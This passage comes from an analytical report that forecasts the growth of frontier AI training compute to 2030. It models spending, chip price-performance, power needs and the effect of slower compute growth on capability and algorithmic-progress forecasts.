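Adding sites also doesn't reduce the cost of the chips, because the 10 GW run needs 3.7 million of them whether they are in one place or in 23. A longer run lowers the purchase price, because a cluster half the size can do the same work in twice the time. But the run still uses the same number of chip-hours, so its amortized cost hardly changes.

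## What the limits imply for forecasts of run size

Since a developer has to pay for its chips however it arranges a run, the growth of its runs depends on its spending and on how quickly computation gets cheaper:

Growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance (computing speed per dollar) improves 1.49× a year. Multiplying that by the 3.5× annual growth in spending on the largest runs gives 5.2×, close to the observed 5× growth in training compute. But cost and compute are not independent measurements, because Epoch AI estimates a run's cost from the chips the developer used, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

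The formula is more useful for working out what happens if spending slows:

| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|
| 3.5×, as since 2020 | 5.2× |
| 1.7×, like the hyperscalers' capital expenditure | 2.5× |
| 1.23×, like the hyperscalers' operating cash flow | 1.8× |
| None | 1.5× |

The hyperscalers would need outside money to sustain growth of 1.7× a year, but at 1.23× they could pay for everything with a constant share of their own cash.

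This method's main weakness is that its rates come from different periods. The 3.5× rate describes training since 2020. Epoch AI fitted the capital expenditure and cash flow rates to the three years ending in March 2026, and the price-performance rate to 2023 through 2025, when progress was very uneven. The 90% interval for growth in price-performance is 1.36× to 1.66× a year, so the 2.5× in the table could be anything from 2.3× to 2.8× even if spending grows as assumed.

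The price-performance figure also covers only chips, at their rated speed, and not servers or networks. It is adjusted for inflation, unlike the spending figures, but the unadjusted rate of 1.45× gives nearly the same results.

A slowdown in spending takes time to slow the growth of total computing power, because companies keep using the chips they already have. Suppose the computing power that companies buy each year has been growing 2.5× annually, and their spending then stops growing. If nobody retired any chips, the installed total would still grow 1.9× in the first year and 1.7× in the second, before settling near 1.5× a year. This is one reason Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stall in 2029, even if frontier compute grows more slowly.

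### Four paths to 2030

Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. Five years of steady growth from there gives:

| Growth a year | Run in mid-2030 (FLOP) | Above 2 × 10^29 by then? | Power | Price of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.6 × 10^30 | Yes, from early 2029 | 50 GW | $1.5 trillion |
| 4× | 5 × 10^29 | Yes, from late 2029 | 17 GW | $500 billion |
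| 2.5× | 5 × 10^28 | No, not until early 2032 | 1.6 GW | $50 billion |
| 1.8× | 1 × 10^28 | No, not until late 2035 | 0.3 GW | $9 billion |

The threshold of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is the size of the training run that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030. The power column assumes 100-day runs in 8-bit arithmetic on chips that get 40% more efficient each year, and the price column assumes $30 billion per gigawatt.

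On the 5× path, a single run would need about as much power as EPRI and Epoch AI expect all American AI data centers to use in 2030. Its cluster would cost 50% more than the four largest hyperscalers will probably spend on everything in 2027. Longer runs and better chips could greatly reduce the power needed. A six-month run would need about 28 GW. If developers can also get the full rated speed out of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and later chips keep improving 40% a year, the requirement drops to about 9 GW. That is still as much as OpenAI plans for all its Stargate sites together, so the path isn't impossible, but nearly everything would have to go well.

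The 4× path is easier to defend. It requires 17 GW, just above the top of EPRI's range for the largest run of 2030, and a developer could spread that load over several sites. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy. That conclusion is much more defensible if "current rates" means 4× rather than 5×, since the two paths differ threefold by 2030.

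On the 2.5× path, by contrast, a 1.6 GW cluster would fit on one campus of a size that developers are already building, and $50 billion is less than a quarter of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026. So if spending on runs grows only as fast as hyperscalers' capital expenditure, money should limit the largest run this decade before power at a single site does.

On the 1.8× path, the largest cluster of 2030 would be about the size of the one OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and nearly all further growth would come from better chips. Astra's run used roughly 1% of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. If a developer with that much room to expand its largest run stayed on this path, it would probably be by choice.

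The two lower paths may be too low because they assume that the largest run takes a fixed share of spending, and that share could rise. If a company's compute budget grows 1.7× a year and the cost of its largest run grows 3.5×, the run's share doubles each year. Starting from the same 1% in September 2026, it would reach 12% in early 2030, which corresponds to a 90-day run on half the company's chips. After that, the run's cost could grow only as fast as the budget. Epoch AI similarly thought in September 2025 that laboratories could keep growing their runs 5× a year for another one to two years after growth in their total compute slowed.

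Known runs have stayed close to the lower paths. By September 2026 the 5× path had reached 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the 4× path 2.5 × 10^27, the 2.5× path 1.5 × 10^27 and the 1.8× path 10^27. Astra's disclosed chips imply between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^27. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for a similar run, probably the one behind Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gets the same number for Mythos by assuming a 300 MW cluster running for three months at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. These inputs are plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed them.

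One year is too short to tell which path training runs are following, because a developer could catch up with a single large site. If Meta's Hyperion campus reaches the size that Epoch AI expects by January 2028, a 100-day run on all of it, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, would use about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the 2.8 × 10^28 that the 5× path reaches at that date.

Growth needn't be steady either. Nesov projects that the largest run will grow from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. That is 3.9× a year for two years and 2.2× a year for the next three, which fits his argument that spending will level off after 2027 to 2029. In this projection, the largest run passes 2 × 10^29 FLOP about a year later than Epoch AI's estimate allows. A forecaster who expects money to run out and one who expects growth to continue to 2030 can therefore predict similar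 run sizes.

### Telling a limit from a choice

A run that falls below the trend doesn't prove there is a shortage, and GPT-5 is the clearest example. Each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5.

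The explanation is that developers had started to gain more from extra compute in post-training than in pretraining. Until about September 2024, they typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they found reasoning techniques that made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that with these techniques, developers could cut pretraining by about nine tenths and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now takes $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

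Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5 because it lacked enough good post-training data, as well as the time and compute for the necessary experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, OpenAI was falling behind Anthropic in coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and saw this as a disaster.

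So OpenAI was not completely free to choose the size of GPT-5's final run. It was short of compute for experiments and had little time before it had to release something. But a bigger cluster for the final run would not have helped, and neither money nor electricity in general was running out. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

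(The estimates for these models don't fit together perfectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts GPT-5 at about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, with similar performance. That is about 10^26 FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's current figure of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong if GPT-5 really was the smaller run.)

Epoch AI also predicted that the dip would be temporary. It reasoned that developers could scale up post-training by perhaps 10× every four months, and that at this rate post-training would soon take up a large part of the training budget. After that, better post-training would need bigger runs again. This prediction seems to have come true within a year, since Astra's disclosed chips imply 12 to 25 times the compute estimated for GPT-4.5.

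The best way to test whether a resource limits run size is to see what a developer does when it gets more of that resource. By that test, capacity didn't limit GPT-5, since OpenAI's capacity tripled that year. Astra is harder to judge, because its run may have filled the Abilene site, which now has four times as much power. The site probably limited Astra if OpenAI's next run there is several times larger; otherwise, OpenAI probably had better uses for the chips.

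Safety concerns can also delay a run. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, after pausing some other training for two weeks. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about the model, quotes an August report that Astra's release depended on clearing new safeguards. A pause doesn't necessarily make a run smaller, but it can make the run fall below the trend on a chart of run size by date. If the trend is 5× a year, a model that comes out three months late appears a third below it.

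### What slower growth does to capability forecasts

Many forecasts of AI capabilities extend trends from years when compute was growing very fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much later such forecasts would come true if compute growth slowed. They used the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a person needs to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

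Their model has two parts:

Time horizon = F(A × C)

Yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the compute used in training and E is the compute used in experiments. A is the quality of the algorithms, which multiplies training compute, so doubling A is equivalent to doubling C. The second line means that algorithms improve through experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find as A rises.

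If E keeps growing at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. When training and experiments both grow in step with total R&D compute, this gives:

Growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute

Here γ is the effect of training compute with algorithms held fixed. The growth rates are logarithmic, so 2× a year is half as fast as 4× a year. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

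This only works if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose developers trained models of several sizes with the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within these families, and 95% after they corrected for runs with an inefficient balance of model size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon. They don't treat the result as decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

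The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach a one-month horizon with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. With an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow years. If the leveling off is real, diminishing returns make the delays longer, and even a one-week horizon comes seven years late, compared with two years in the main forecast.

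In the OpenAI data, time horizon and R&D compute grew at almost the same rate, so in the model the horizon doubles about as often as R&D compute does. On the paths above, that means every six months if R&D compute grows 4× a year, every nine months at 2.5×, and every 14 months at 1.8×. These figures apply only when growth slows in a company's total R&D compute. If a power shortage at one site limits the largest run, the company can use its other chips for experiments, and the effect on capabilities should be smaller.

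Events since 2024 fit the model badly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2024 at 89 days, or growth of about 17× a year. Under the model, that would have required R&D compute to grow 17× a year as well, but OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4× a year. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has also risen faster. According to Epoch AI, it has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning techniques.

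The model describes steady progress, so it can't be expected to predict a sudden improvement like reasoning. Some of the acceleration may also come from post-training compute, which grew extremely fast but from such a small base that it hardly shows in a company's total compute. Even so, the link between compute and capability is too loose for the 2033 date to be more than an illustration, and the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

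### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

Forecasts of delay could be wrong if developers who can't get more compute find better ways to use what they have. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) imply that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5×, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×.

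Forecasters often multiply physical compute and algorithmic progress into a single quantity called effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does this and arrives at a deliberately conservative 10× a year. Suppose physical compute slows from 5× a year to 2.5×. The effect on effective compute depends on what happens to the algorithms:

| Assumption about algorithms | Effective compute grows more slowly by |
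|---|---|
| They keep improving 60× a year | 12% |
| They keep improving 3× a year | 26% |
| They slow in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 43% |

A sharp slowdown in the growth of run sizes might hardly affect capabilities, or it might cut the pace of progress nearly in half. To fully offset the slowdown, algorithms that now improve 3.5× a year would have to improve 7× a year. Both rates lie within the published range, but that range reflects uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve today, not evidence that they would improve faster if growth in compute slowed.

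Whitfill and colleagues assume that fewer experiments mean slower progress. They chose this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, but it is plausible, because laboratories wouldn't spend most of their research compute on experiments if ideas alone were enough. They also tried a version in which progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With estimates for OpenAI, where the staff has grown 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding human researchers therefore changes the result little, though adding AI researchers might change it more.

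AI systems that do the research themselves could change much more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, expects limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth "somewhat", partly offset by more investment in algorithms. It also expects substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds unconvincing the objection that research needs experiments that use a lot of compute, and sees a good chance that AI could accelerate its own improvement without any additional hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, so their forecast holds only until it starts.

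*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) takes a position in between. In its model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, and more capable AI makes the same compute up to ten times as productive. If compute grows 4× a year, it takes about 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Solving the same equations with compute growing 2.5× a year gives 21 months, and solving them with no growth gives about 32. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, slowing compute growth from 4× to 2.5× a year would stretch 18 months of progress to 27.

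These numbers come from assumptions, since nobody has yet observed the stage that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes. They still show that the disagreement depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes research much more productive, the compute already in place matters more than how fast it grows, but if experiments remain the bottleneck, a limit on compute slows everything.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that algorithms would fully replace compute. Research agents may be much better at making progress that benchmarks can measure than at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. Progress on benchmarks could then continue during a compute slowdown while AI's broader usefulness fell behind. In 2022, CSET also judged that efficiency gains were unlikely to fully offset slower growth in compute, but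 this prediction remains untested.

Progress in algorithms also affects the size of future runs, because developers pay for those runs with revenue from existing models. If new models improve less because compute grows more slowly, customers will probably spend less on them, leaving less money for the next cluster. If better algorithms keep models improving, revenue can keep growing through a temporary shortage of chips or power, and developers will still be able to pay for larger runs when the shortage ends.
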